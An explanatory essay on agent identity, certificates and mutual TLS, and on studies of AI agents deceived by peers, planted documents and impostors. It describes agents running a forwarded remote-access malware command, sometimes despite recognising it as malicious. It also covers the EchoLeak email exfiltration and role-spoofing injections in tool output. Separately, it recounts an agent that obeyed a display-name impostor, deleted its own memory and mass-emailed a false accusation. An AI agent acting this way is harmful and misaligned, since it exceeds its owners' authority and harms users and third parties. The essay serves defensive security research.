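# Impersonation, over-trust and certificates between cooperating AI agents

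## Agent identity, trust and certificates

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a company's payment software. In a multi-agent system, several connected agents divide a task and send each other requests, findings and credentials, usually as text over a network. An agent that receives a message has little evidence of who sent it, because any program that can reach the network can write another agent's name in the text.

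Networked software commonly uses certificates to identify who is at the other end of a connection. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a cryptographic key to a named party for a limited time. Web browsers use certificates to tell a bank's site from a copy of it. Agents could use the same method: each would have a certificate, which its peers would check against an authority they all trust. This is meant to stop an outsider from impersonating a cooperating agent. How much security it provides depends on what a certificate check establishes, which is much narrower than the word "trust" suggests.

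### Three agents and the boundaries between them

Suppose a company uses three agents to handle its purchases. An employee gives the planning agent a goal, such as renewing a software licence if it still costs no more than 5,000 euros. The planning agent asks the research agent for the current price and the supplier's bank details. The research agent reads the supplier's website, old invoices and whatever else it finds, and sends back a short report. If the price is within the limit, the planning agent asks the payments agent to transfer the money. Only the payments agent has access to the company's bank account.

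A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that do not deserve equal trust. This small system has at least four. The employee's instruction crosses one, since employees have spending limits. Web pages cross another when they enter the research agent, because anyone may have written them. The research agent's report crosses a third on its way to the planning agent, and the transfer request crosses a fourth before it reaches the payments agent, where a mistake costs money. A single boundary around the company's network, with free communication inside it, is not enough, because the research agent brings in outside text with every page it reads.

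Impersonation occurs when one party gets another to take it for someone else. For example, a program that has gained a foothold on the company's network might send the payments agent a transfer request that opens with the planning agent's name, and the payments agent might pay. Over-trust is acting on a correctly identified peer's request or report without the check that its content needs. Suppose a fraudster puts a false account number on a web page. The research agent reports the number accurately, the planning agent copies it into its request, and the payments agent sends the fraudster the money. Every message came from the agent whose name it carried, but comparing the account number with the one on last year's invoice would probably have been enough to prevent the payment. Preventing impersonation does not prevent over-trust, and could make it worse if developers drop the content check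 because the sender's name has been verified.

Authentication establishes who sent a message, authorization determines whether that sender may have what it asks for, and both need the same care. If the research agent requests a transfer under its own name, the payments agent should refuse even after authenticating the request, because the research agent's job of looking up prices doesn't entitle it to move money. An authorization rule might be "Only the planning agent may request transfers, up to 5,000 euros each." Without authentication, this rule is worthless, since any program could claim to be the planning agent. Authentication without such a rule is not much better, because it would identify an agent that emptied the account but not stop it.

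### Signatures, certificates and chains

The simplest way for the planning agent to authenticate itself is to send a secret, such as a password, an API key or an access token. Engineers call this a bearer secret, because anyone who presents it gets access. The weakness is that sending the secret gives a copy to the payments agent, and perhaps also leaves copies in its log files and on any server that relayed the message. Each copy works as well as the original. With agents, the secret can also end up in the text that the language model is working from, and the model can repeat that text to someone who words a request cleverly.

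A digital signature lets an agent prove that it has a secret without sending it. The agent generates a pair of keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key, the message and the signature can check whether the signature is valid.

A scheme that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised in the late 1980s lets an agent sign a message without revealing its private key. All parties agree on a mathematical group and an element g of it, chosen so that raising g to a power is easy but recovering the exponent is infeasible. The private key is a random exponent x, and the public key is y = g^x. To sign a message m, the agent picks a fresh random number k, computes r = g^k, hashes r and m together into a number c, and publishes r and s = k + c·x. The verifier recomputes c and checks whether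 g^s equals r·y^c. The two sides match for a genuine signature because g^(k + c·x) = g^k · (g^x)^c. Changing one letter of m changes c, so they no longer match. The verifier never needs x, and the signature does not reveal it because the random k masks it in the sum.

A public key does not identify its owner. If a stranger sends the payments agent a public key and claims it belongs to the planning agent, signatures that verify under that key prove only that the stranger has the matching private key. A certificate links a public key to a name. It contains the holder's name and public key, its validity dates, a serial number, the issuer's name and often some limits on what the key may do, all signed by the issuer. The issuer is a certificate authority (CA), whose job is to confirm that the applicant is entitled to the name before signing.

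The verifier now needs the CA's public key and a reason to trust it, so the company manually installs the CA's own certificate, the root, on each agent's machine in advance. CAs seldom use the root key for everyday signing. They use it to certify an intermediate authority, which certifies the agents, so the payments agent receives a chain of certificates. It checks the signature on the planning agent's certificate with the intermediate authority's public key, then checks the signature on the intermediate authority's certificate with the root's public key, which it already trusts because the company installed the root.

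The payments agent must also check that the intermediate certificate permits its holder to issue certificates. Otherwise, the research agent could use its own valid certificate to sign a new one in the planning agent's name. The payments agent cannot trust a root certificate merely because it arrived with the message, since anyone can make one. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) lets senders leave the root out of the chain because verifiers must get it independently.

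### A mutual TLS handshake, step by step

Transport Layer Security, or TLS, is the protocol that encrypts most traffic on the web. Rescorla's text is its current standard, a minor revision of the 2018 version. When a browser connects to an online shop, usually only the shop presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both ends present one and prove that they hold the matching private key. Here the planning agent opens the connection, which makes it the client and the payments agent the server. The handshake runs as follows.

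1. The planning agent opens with a message that contains a fresh random number, a list of the signature algorithms it can verify, and its public half of a key exchange.
2. The payments agent answers with a random number and a public half of its own. Each agent combines its own secret half with the other's public half, and both arrive at the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. From here on they encrypt the handshake. Neither knows yet who the other is, and an attacker sitting between them could have run one key exchange with each.
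3. The payments agent asks for a client certificate. TLS treats this request as optional, and without it the planning agent would send no certificate and the connection would not be mutual. The payments agent can add a list of the CAs that it accepts.
4. The payments agent sends its certificate chain, with its own certificate first. It then sends a signature, made with its private key, over a hash of the whole handshake up to that point. A message called Finished follows, a checksum that only a party with the shared secret can compute.
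5. The planning agent checks that the chain leads to a root it already has, that the certificates are within their dates, and that the name in the first certificate is the one it set out to reach. It verifies the signature with the public key from that certificate, and then the Finished message.
6. The planning agent sends its own chain, signature and Finished message, and the payments agent checks them in turn. Then the request for a transfer can travel.

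The signature in the fourth step deserves a closer look, since the proof of identity rests on it. The agent signs the following string of bytes:

64 spaces ‖ "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify" ‖ a zero byte ‖ Hash(handshake so far, certificate)

The hash covers the random numbers and key-exchange halves of this particular connection, so a recorded signature does not verify on any other. This also stops an attacker in the middle, who runs one key exchange with the planning agent and another with the payments agent. The two handshakes have different hashes, so if the attacker forwards the payments agent's real certificate and signature to the planning agent, the signature does not verify. When the planning agent signs, the label contains "client" instead of "server", so a signature made in one role cannot be used in the other. The 64 spaces guard against an older attack, in which attackers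 got a server to sign a message whose first 32 bytes they had chosen.

The Finished message is a keyed hash over the handshake, the certificate and the signature, using a key that the agent derives from the shared secret. Rescorla says its purpose is to bind the endpoint's identity to the exchanged keys. Without that binding, the planning agent could confirm that the payments agent had taken part in some handshake, but not that the payments agent was at the other end of this encrypted channel.

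Much of the fifth step lies outside TLS itself. Rescorla leaves the detailed procedure for validating certificates to a separate standard, and leaves it to the designers of each application protocol to decide how to interpret the certificates and verify identities. This matters more for agents than for browsers, because a browser always has an address to compare with the certificate. The planning agent also knew which name to expect, because it was connecting to the payments agent. The payments agent had no particular name to expect. Checking the planning agent's certificate gives it a name, but someone has to write the code that uses that name.

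The standard also lets a server send data as soon as it has sent its own Finished message, and Rescorla points out that this data goes to a client that has not yet authenticated. A payments agent that opened every conversation with the account balance would therefore reveal the balance to anyone who connected.

### Where an impostor fails

An impostor that poses as the payments agent without a certificate fails, because TLS requires a server that authenticates by certificate to send one, and the planning agent must end the handshake if the certificate message is empty. The impostor might instead send a copy of the payments agent's real certificate, which is not secret because the payments agent sends it to every client. The copy passes the chain, date and name checks, but the impostor fails the signature check because it does not have the private key, and the planning agent must then end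 the handshake.

The same program can more easily pose as the planning agent. When the server requests a certificate, a client with no suitable one replies with an empty message, and Rescorla allows the server either to abort or to "continue the handshake without client authentication". A payments agent therefore stops this impostor only if its operators have set it to require a certificate. If they have set it only to request one, the handshake completes and the connection is encrypted, but the payments agent has not verified who is on the other end.

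A certificate from an unknown CA fails a different check, the one on its chain. Anyone can run a CA with free software, so an attacker can issue itself a certificate in the planning agent's name. The name and dates are correct, and the signature verifies because the attacker holds the certificate's private key, but the chain ends at a root that the payments agent does not have. Here again the standard lets the server either abort or continue while treating the client as unauthenticated. Developers who turn off chain checking to silence errors in a test system, and forget to turn it back on, remove the only check that this attacker cannot pass.

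An impostor with a valid certificate in another name is a harder case. Suppose an attacker has taken over the research agent, which has a genuine certificate for the name "research" from the company's own CA. If it poses as the payments agent, the planning agent finds a valid chain, dates and signature, but closes the connection because the name is "research" instead of "payments". If it poses as the planning agent to the payments agent, the whole handshake succeeds, because the research agent has correctly authenticated itself as the research agent. The attempt then fails only if the payments agent takes the name from the certificate and looks it up in its list of agents that may request transfers. A carelessly written payments agent might check only that the handshake succeeded, read the sender's name from the text of the request, and make the payment. The impersonation would then succeed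 as it did before, even though every agent has a certificate and the CA works.

### What a completed handshake proves

The payments agent's checks establish only that the party at the other end of the connection holds the private key matching the public key that a trusted CA certified for the name "planner". To conclude that this party is the planning agent, the payments agent must also assume that the CA gave the certificate to the right program and that nobody else has obtained the key. A thief with a copy of the private key passes every check, so key storage, short certificate lifetimes and revocation (cancelling a certificate before it expires) matter as much as the handshake.

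A certificate check can also go out of date. TLS lets two parties resume an earlier session with a key left over from it, without exchanging certificates again. Rescorla limits each resumption ticket to seven days, but notes that a server can extend the original check indefinitely by issuing new tickets, and recommends a cap on the total time that takes into account the certificate's lifetime and the chance of revocation. If the company revoked the planning agent's certificate on a Monday, a payments agent that still honoured Sunday's ticket could go on accepting the planning agent's requests for days.

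The proof also holds only within the connection. Both ends of a TLS session hold the keys that protect its data, so the payments agent could have fabricated any message in its own record, and an auditor cannot use that record to show what the planning agent asked for. If the payments agent passes the request on to a fourth agent, the fourth agent can authenticate the payments agent but must rely on its claim about where the request came from. To verify that the planning agent authorized the request, the auditor and the fourth agent need the planning agent's signature on the request itself.

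A basic certificate contains a name and a key, but no permissions, such as a spending limit. The company has to keep the 5,000-euro limit in a rule outside the certificate, and the payments agent has to check that rule for each request.

The handshake also doesn't ensure that messages are true. The research agent's report arrives unaltered, from the research agent, with the fraudster's account number in it. Encryption protects the number whether or not it is correct. The handshake doesn't reveal the other agent's intentions either. Suppose the company lets its planning agent negotiate directly with an agent that the supplier runs. A certificate can establish that the other agent belongs to the supplier, but not that it will quote a fair price, which the CA never checked.

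The limit most specific to agents is that a certificate does not show whether the language model has been manipulated. The private key belongs to the software around the model, which completes the handshake in the same way whatever text the model has been reading. Prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its input as if it were a legitimate instruction, changes what the agent asks for but not its identity. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on the website of the US standards institute NIST, describes a real case called EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the variant on the slides, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker. Copilot did this with the victim's own permissions, so an identity check would have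 found nothing wrong. Sotiropoulos concludes that "zero trust", the practice of verifying every request even from inside the network, still matters but is not enough alone.

### The OWASP category

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of software risks, includes Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) in its list for AI agents. OWASP (2025) describes the 2026 edition as a peer-reviewed framework developed by more than 100 experts. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarize ASI03 as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

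Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, gives a fuller definition on a slide marked as a release candidate. In this definition, weak scoping (permissions that are too broad) and dynamic delegation (agents handing each other authority during a task) lead to privilege escalation and "cross-agent impersonation". This happens through stored credentials, inherited roles or authority that nobody meant to pass on. In the slide's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. During a handover, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have few privileges. An attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and it uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without authority has induced it to use the authority it holds.

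Certificates would help with part of this. The token is a bearer secret, so the coordinating agent could use it just by having it. If GitHub had also required proof of a private key that never left the coding assistant, the leaked token would have been useless on its own. But if the attacker had persuaded the coding assistant itself to delete the repository, the assistant would have supplied that proof and the deletion would have succeeded. The excessive permission is an authorization fault, and authenticating the agent does not reduce it.

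A neighbouring entry, ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, is closer to what mutual TLS was built for. Sotiropoulos defines it as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation" in exchanges between agents, which lets attackers alter messages, replay them or redirect an agent's goals. In an example involving Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to find and message one another, an attacker registers a fake agent under a copy of a real agent's description. The other agents accept it and send it their coordination messages. A private key should be harder to copy than a description, so agents that required a certificate for the name in the description would detect the fake. TLS does not perform semantic validation, which means checking whether the content of a message makes sense and is acceptable.

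The list ranks risks by expert judgement and does not measure how often each failure occurs, so its strength as evidence is open to question. In its press release, OWASP (2025) highlights identity and privilege abuse as one of three threats, and states that a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the ten risks are not theoretical, and they attach a named incident to six of them. The four without one include identity abuse and insecure communication between agents.

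In the slides, Sotiropoulos recommends message signing and mutual authentication to counter spoofed messages between agents. For identity and credentials, Sotiropoulos recommends issuing tokens that work only within one workflow and checking an agent's authority for as long as the task runs.

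## Models that obey a peer agent after refusing a user

Mutual authentication lets the payments agent verify that a request came from the planning agent, but its language model still has to decide whether to act on it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) sent a harmful command to 18 models by three routes: from a user, from a retrieved document and from another agent. Every model ran the command at least once when it came from another agent, including models that had refused it by the other routes. The researchers conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy. This conclusion is less well supported than the result, because the wording of the request and the model's standing instructions changed along with the sender.

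### Three routes to the same terminal

The command was to unpack and start a program that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. Lupinacci and colleagues ran all the tests on their own virtual machines. Each tested model controlled an agent that could run commands in a Linux terminal with an ordinary user's rights, so nothing else prevented the program from running once the model complied.

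On the user route, the attacker typed the command directly to the agent, along with a message pressing the model to run it. This route was the baseline for how well a model recognises a harmful request.

On the document route, an innocent user asked the agent an ordinary question, and the agent looked up the answer in a knowledge base. A knowledge base is a store of documents; software fetches relevant passages from it and adds them to the model's input. The attacker had planted the same request in one of the documents, in text invisible to human readers.

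The peer route needed two agents. The calling agent talked to the user and read the documents, much as the planning and research agents do in the purchasing example, but it had no terminal. The invoked agent had one, and its job was to carry out the calling agent's requests and return the output. The attacker again planted hidden text in a document. The calling agent read it but could not run the command itself, so it passed only the command to the invoked agent, without the message urging that it be run.

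For the last two routes, the attacker only needed to be able to add text to some of the documents. This is realistic where an outside company hosts the knowledge base or where customers can upload files. The attacker could not see the model's internals or the search software's settings. The researchers made the attack easier in one way, by keeping the whole malicious text in a single passage so that the software would fetch it in one piece.

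Lupinacci and colleagues tested each model on each route with six versions of the request, combining three ways of writing the command with two pressing messages. They ran each version up to three times, each in a fresh conversation, and called a model vulnerable on a route if even one run succeeded.

### How many models ran the command

By that rule, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to the user, 15 (83.3%) to the document and all 18 to the peer agent. Llama 4 was the only model that refused the user but ran the command for a peer. It also refused the document, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, which both obeyed the user.

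The rule is also strict. A model with an independent 15% chance of giving in on each attempt would count as vulnerable about 95% of the time after 18 attempts. The sensitivity analysis is more informative because it lists the outcome for each version of the request. For eight of the models, the table shows how many of the six versions led the model to run the command.

| Model | From a user | From a document | From a peer agent |
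|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Across all 18 models, the command succeeded in about 80 of the 108 combinations of model and version (about 74%) when it came from a user, about 63 (58%) when it came from a document and about 88 (81%) when it came from a peer. The first four models in the table account for most of the rise from user to peer. They were the most resistant to a user, but lost most of that resistance when the command came from another agent. Among the other 14, the user and peer counts never differ by more than two, and five of these models obeyed the peer slightly less often than the user. A difference of one version means little with so few runs, but the models don't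 all seem to obey peers more readily than users.

On the user route, the least effective wording worked on about half of the 18 models and the most effective on about 16. On the peer route, one wording worked on all 18. The pressing message on that route reached only the calling agent, not the invoked agent. One way of writing the command succeeded with about 15 models under one message and about nine under the other. If the invoked agent received the same bare command both times, the difference must come from chance or from how the calling agent passed the command on. The peer route therefore tests both agents together, and a failure does not necessarily mean that the invoked agent refused.

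Five models identified the command from the user as malicious but ran it anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to a flaw they call "capability implies permission", in which a model treats having a tool for a task as a reason to do the task. In most runs on the other two routes, the user also received a correct answer to the original question and had no sign that anything else had happened.

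### Whether models trust their peers

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that only trust between agents could explain the outcome, because they kept each agent's internal structure the same, but several other things differed. The user's message pressed the model to act at once and without asking, which is persuasive but also a warning sign, and the invoked agent never saw that message. To separate the effect of the sender from that of the wording, the researchers would have had to send the bare command from a user as well, and Llama 4 might have run it.

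The system prompts, or standing instructions, also differed. The user-route prompt described the model as a technical assistant whose users may send text, explanations or commands. The invoked agent's prompt added: "You are invoked by other agents to complete specific operations." This told the model that commands from other agents are its normal work. Both prompts asked the model to work "efficiently and securely". The researchers never told the model that the calling agent reads untrusted documents or might be compromised, so the 100% result does not show what a model does when it has reason to doubt its peer. They deliberately kept the prompts short to test the models' built-in security, and they built only one application for each route.

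A follow-up in the same study is evidence against the idea that models generally trust peers. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether another computer responds, and tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker could still get the command through this tool by putting it in a user's request or a document. The attack failed with all three models when it came from a peer, because each model took only the computer's address from the request. If models obeyed peers more readily than users, the peer's request should have worked at least as well as the user's. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a persuasive message, which means that the wording mattered more than the sender in this test.

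*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested separately three things that usually change together when an instruction comes from a different source: its position in the input, the role under which it arrives (such as system, user or tool) and the label that names its author. The wording stayed fixed, and the tests covered 14 models with public weights and about 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the earlier one in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to 23 to 63%. The conflicts were harmless, such as which file to write, so the figures do not carry over to malware, but they show that position alone can decide which instruction a model follows. On the document route in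 Calabria, the planted request shared the input with a genuine question, while the invoked agent received a command with no competing request.

Their results also cast doubt on whether a stricter system prompt would have been a reliable remedy. A policy that a developer puts in the system message is supposed to outrank everything else. But in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed a policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same words were in a user message that carried the operator's label. The drop ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Part of it may come from the tool definitions, which are also in the system message.

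*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the label on a message affects how models treat it. Models received the evidence for a factual question along with another agent's answer. When that answer was wrong, the models often gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right. On one set of questions, they did so about equally often whether the message was labelled as a teammate's, labelled as an unverified tool's output, or not labelled at all. Telling the models to put their evidence first did not reduce the errors. This suggests that models often follow what a message states with little regard to who sent it, although copying a wrong fact is a smaller step than running a harmful command.

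Labels do affect how models respond to other agents in other settings. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports that a coordinating agent adopted a subordinate agent's advice in 56.2% of cases under one displayed model name and 70.8% under another. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), one sentence about group membership changed how far a model conformed to its peers' answers, and an invented group with no content had more effect than a real difference in architecture. However, those peers were scripted and the model replied only once. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) is closer to the Calabria set-up. One agent made unsafe requests of another, and agents with the lower status complied more often. An agent whose prompt says that others invoke it is plainly subordinate, so its assigned role could explain part of the Calabria result without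 any special trust in machines.

Access to tools may explain why so many models obeyed the user in the first place. It cannot explain why four models behaved differently with a peer, because all three Calabria routes gave the model a terminal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving a model tools lowered its refusals of harmful requests, but describing it as an agent did not. One small model, Qwen3-8B, refused 97.1% of these requests in ordinary conversation and 99.0% when described as an agent.

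Some evidence points the other way. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), groups of agents working in a shared environment typically rechecked a peer's claims before acting on them. But a claim about the state of a file is easy to check, and a command contains much less that the receiving agent can verify.

The Calabria study is good evidence that an agent with a terminal will run harmful commands that another agent forwards, but much weaker evidence about why. I would expect much the same result from an agent given a bare command, access to a tool and a prompt that makes obedience its job, even if it had no beliefs about peers.

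### What lowered the rate

The 18 model versions date from November 2024 to July 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the percentages should not be used as estimates for current models. The circumstances that lowered the rate will probably remain relevant for longer.

Restricting the tool stopped the peer attack when the tool was a connection checker, which can do very little. The attack succeeded again with all three models when the researchers substituted a file-search program that has an option for starting other programs. A restriction therefore has to cover everything the tool can be made to do. Lupinacci and colleagues propose software between the model and the terminal that would check each command against fixed rules before running it, but they left building and testing it to future work.

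In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, an independent check cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 34.9%. The check has to come before the agent acts, because 96.1% of the dangerous actions that agents completed left the harmful change in place.

Stating in the prompt whose instructions take priority takes less effort but is less dependable. Laddha and colleagues tagged each instruction with a numbered rank and told the models that lower numbers take priority. Among replies that followed one of the instructions, the share that followed the higher-priority one rose from 75.7% to 95.4% when the large model Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering. When they also counted replies that followed neither, no model reached 95%, even with only two ranks. The models also rarely mentioned that their instructions conflicted, so a user would seldom learn that a model had not followed one of them.

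### Text that passes for the user's

In the peer attack, the invoked agent may have known that another agent was asking, but models, including newer ones, can also mistake the source of a text. A language model receives a conversation as one stream of text, in which reserved markers separate the messages and a role follows each marker. Ordinary text cannot contain a real marker, so a model could always find the true role by looking back to the last marker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models instead infer the role from how a passage sounds. Models mistook forged reasoning planted in a prompt or a tool's output for their own, which raised the success rate of attacks on leading models from almost zero to 60%.

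Edelman, Edelman and colleagues tested whether text in a tool's output can pass for a message from the user, which they call role spoofing (*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, October 2026). Their planted text imitated users' writing style and used ordinary characters to mimic the markers that label user messages. They took pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office work built for testing prompt injection. In each pair, the user requested one task and the planted text contained a request for the other.

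Counting how often a model carried out the planted task would mix two questions. A model might refuse because it saw that the request was not the user's, or because it would refuse that task for anyone. Edelman and colleagues therefore also had the real user ask for the planted task, and divided the two rates:

ratio = (share of tasks done when planted) / (share of tasks done when the user asks)

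A ratio near 100% means that the model obeyed the planted text about as readily as the user.

| Model, from highest ratio to lowest | Ratio | Planted in a tool's output | User asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
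| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Claude Opus 5 shows why the division matters. It carried out fewer than a third of the planted tasks, compared with 61.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it was just as reluctant when the user asked. Its low rate therefore reflects caution about the tasks rather than resistance to the false source. The researchers don't think it really prefers planted text to its user, since a ratio of 100% is within the margin of error.

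In another, simpler test, any task could be the user's or the attacker's, including some that would do obvious harm, such as wiring the total of an invoice to an outside account. The planted text succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most resistant model.

The attacker in these tests could insert any characters into a tool's output, which is more freedom than many real tools allow. Under AgentDojo's usual formatting, the attack still reached a ratio of 86.6% with GPT-5.4 but did not succeed with Claude Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, it reached 82.6% with GPT-5.4 and 83.6% with Claude Opus 5. The ratio alone cannot show that a model has mistaken the source, because a model that obeyed everyone equally would also score 100%. The researchers got better evidence by asking two open models who had sent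 a passage. The models attributed part of a tool's output to someone else only where the planted text had fooled them.

Training against one form of the attack did little against the other. The open model Qwen3.5-27B initially misjudged the source of text that imitated either a user's style or the markers of the model's own format. After training on imitated style, it identified the source correctly in every new example of that kind, but never when the text imitated the markers. Training on imitated markers gave the reverse result. A model that resists familiar injections may therefore just be relying on a different unreliable cue.

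The researchers' mitigation compares the true role of each message, which the software already has, with the role the model assigns to each piece of text. To estimate the assigned role, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The software raises an alarm if the model appears to treat part of a tool's output as coming from someone else. On two open models, the probes caught over 99% of the attacks that had fooled the model at least once, with no false alarms on the test data. Asking the model directly was less safe because planted text could include instructions to lie. Such instructions cut detection from 100% to 25% on one model and to zero on the other, while the probe still caught every case.

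A probe of this kind needs access to the model's internals, and Edelman and colleagues note that it cannot detect injections that do not fake a role. The Calabria peer attack did not fake one, since the invoked agent was prompted to expect commands from other agents and the command it received did come from another agent.

### A genuine caller with a valid certificate

Certificates would not have stopped that attack. The calling agent was genuine and was running its proper software with its own key, so its certificate would have passed verification and the harmful command would still have arrived.

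Certificates would have stopped an outsider from posing as the calling agent and sending the bare command directly. That protection is worth having, since all 18 models ran such a command at least once. The Calabria attacker, however, only had to add text to a document, which did not require posing as anyone.

Developers should also be careful about telling the model that a sender is "verified" after a successful check, because the label may make the model less sceptical of the sender's claims. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" backed a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45 to 88% of initially correct answers. It is safer to keep the verified name in ordinary code outside the model, where the authorization check can use it without influencing the model's judgement.

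## Agents that take a display name for an identity

In the Calabria experiment, the harmful command came from the agent whose name it carried. An impostor instead relies on the recipient accepting a name as proof of who is writing, and chat platforms let people choose their own display names. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that caught an impostor in one conversation and obeyed the same impostor in the next.

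The study ran for two weeks in February 2026. Twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat channels, tools and a lasting memory. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, access to a Discord server, and unrestricted use of a command shell. Its memory and standing instructions were text files that it could edit, and OpenClaw added them to the model's input at every turn. Each agent had an owner who set it up and administered it, but other people could message it too.

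Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples, so their results do not show how often any failure occurs. They published the chat logs with a revised web version of the paper, in which they toned down two other findings but kept their account of the impersonation the same. They corrected the length of a conversation between two agents from nine days to about an hour, and reported that an agent that had seemed to follow planted rules readily had refused about half the time.

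### One impostor in two channels

The target was Ash, an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and owned by a researcher called Chris. A non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused to deal with this person any further and said that such requests should go to Chris.

The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed and refused. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes, so the messages from "Chris" had the same ID as the earlier ones.

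The non-owner then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". From there, Ash could not access the earlier conversation, including the suspicions it had recorded. It accepted the person as its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages, and began preparing to shut down its system when asked. The impostor also got Ash to delete the files holding its memory, tool settings, character description and records of past conversations, then renamed the agent and reassigned administrative access to it by adding new instructions. The titles of the published logs describe the files as overwritten and mention a later recovery, so the loss may not have been permanent.

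Several researchers had already tried to pose as an owner and failed, so the agents could resist some attempts at impersonation. But Ash's success in the first channel didn't show that it knew which account belonged to Chris. Ash could tell that one account had changed its name by comparing the new messages with older ones in the same conversation. In the private channel there were no older messages to compare, and Ash apparently had no record of Chris's real ID.

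Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions. This would help on Discord, but the language model would still have to compare the IDs, and the correct ID would be in a file that the agent can edit. Anyone who talked the agent into editing that file could replace the owner's ID with their own. A safer design would have ordinary code, outside the agent's control, compare the IDs before the model sees the message.

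Nine days later, one of the researchers posed as Chris again by the same method. She told Ash that a man with an invented name was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked it to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts, and within minutes several of them were asking her about it. The false identity had deceived only Ash, but the email its contacts received did come from Ash, so checking the sender would not have shown them that anything was wrong.

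### An agent that did not recognise its own messages

Another agent, Flux, mistook its own messages in a Discord channel for those of a second copy of itself, even though they carried its user ID. A researcher had asked Ash to contact Flux there and compare notes on their projects. According to Shapira and colleagues, Flux concluded that either it was running in two sessions at once or a second instance had been started from the same files, and it publicly shared its source code so that the two could compare. Ash described the mistake correctly in the channel but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

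Discord had labelled every message correctly and nobody was impersonating anyone, but Flux did not recognize that the label on its own messages referred to itself. OpenClaw could have prevented the confusion by marking which messages were Flux's, or by not presenting them as new.

### Evidence from the account in dispute

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, resisted a manipulation that resembled the attack on Ash. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher named Andy. A colleague, writing from his own email address, told them he was Andy. He said an impostor had stolen his credentials and now controlled his email and Discord accounts. He asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake Andy" until he recovered the accounts.

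Both agents refused at once. Mira pointed out that the message was urgent, appealed to authority and asked it to distrust established contacts, which are common signs of fraud. The agents then asked for confirmation on Discord. Andy's account replied "I am still me, your creator", and they treated this as proof.

The reply was worth very little. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds that the account is stolen, after the reply = odds before the reply × P(reply if stolen) / P(reply if not stolen)

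A thief using Andy's account would be about as likely as the real Andy to say that he was Andy, so the reply hardly changes the odds. The attacker did not control the Discord account, so the reply was in fact independent of him. The agents could not know that, because he claimed that someone else controlled the account.

Doug and Mira also treated their agreement as a second check, and one of them called it "good redundancy". But they used the same model, had the same owner and relied on the same Discord account. If the account had been stolen, both would probably have been wrong.

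The agents did have some independent evidence. The email came from an unfamiliar address, and most messages of this kind are fraudulent, so refusing was sensible. When the colleague offered a photograph or answers to personal questions as proof, Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control," which was also a sound reason to refuse. But the same refusals would have shut out the real owner, Andy, if he had lost his accounts. The agents needed a method that Andy had set up in advance and that did not depend on Discord or email.

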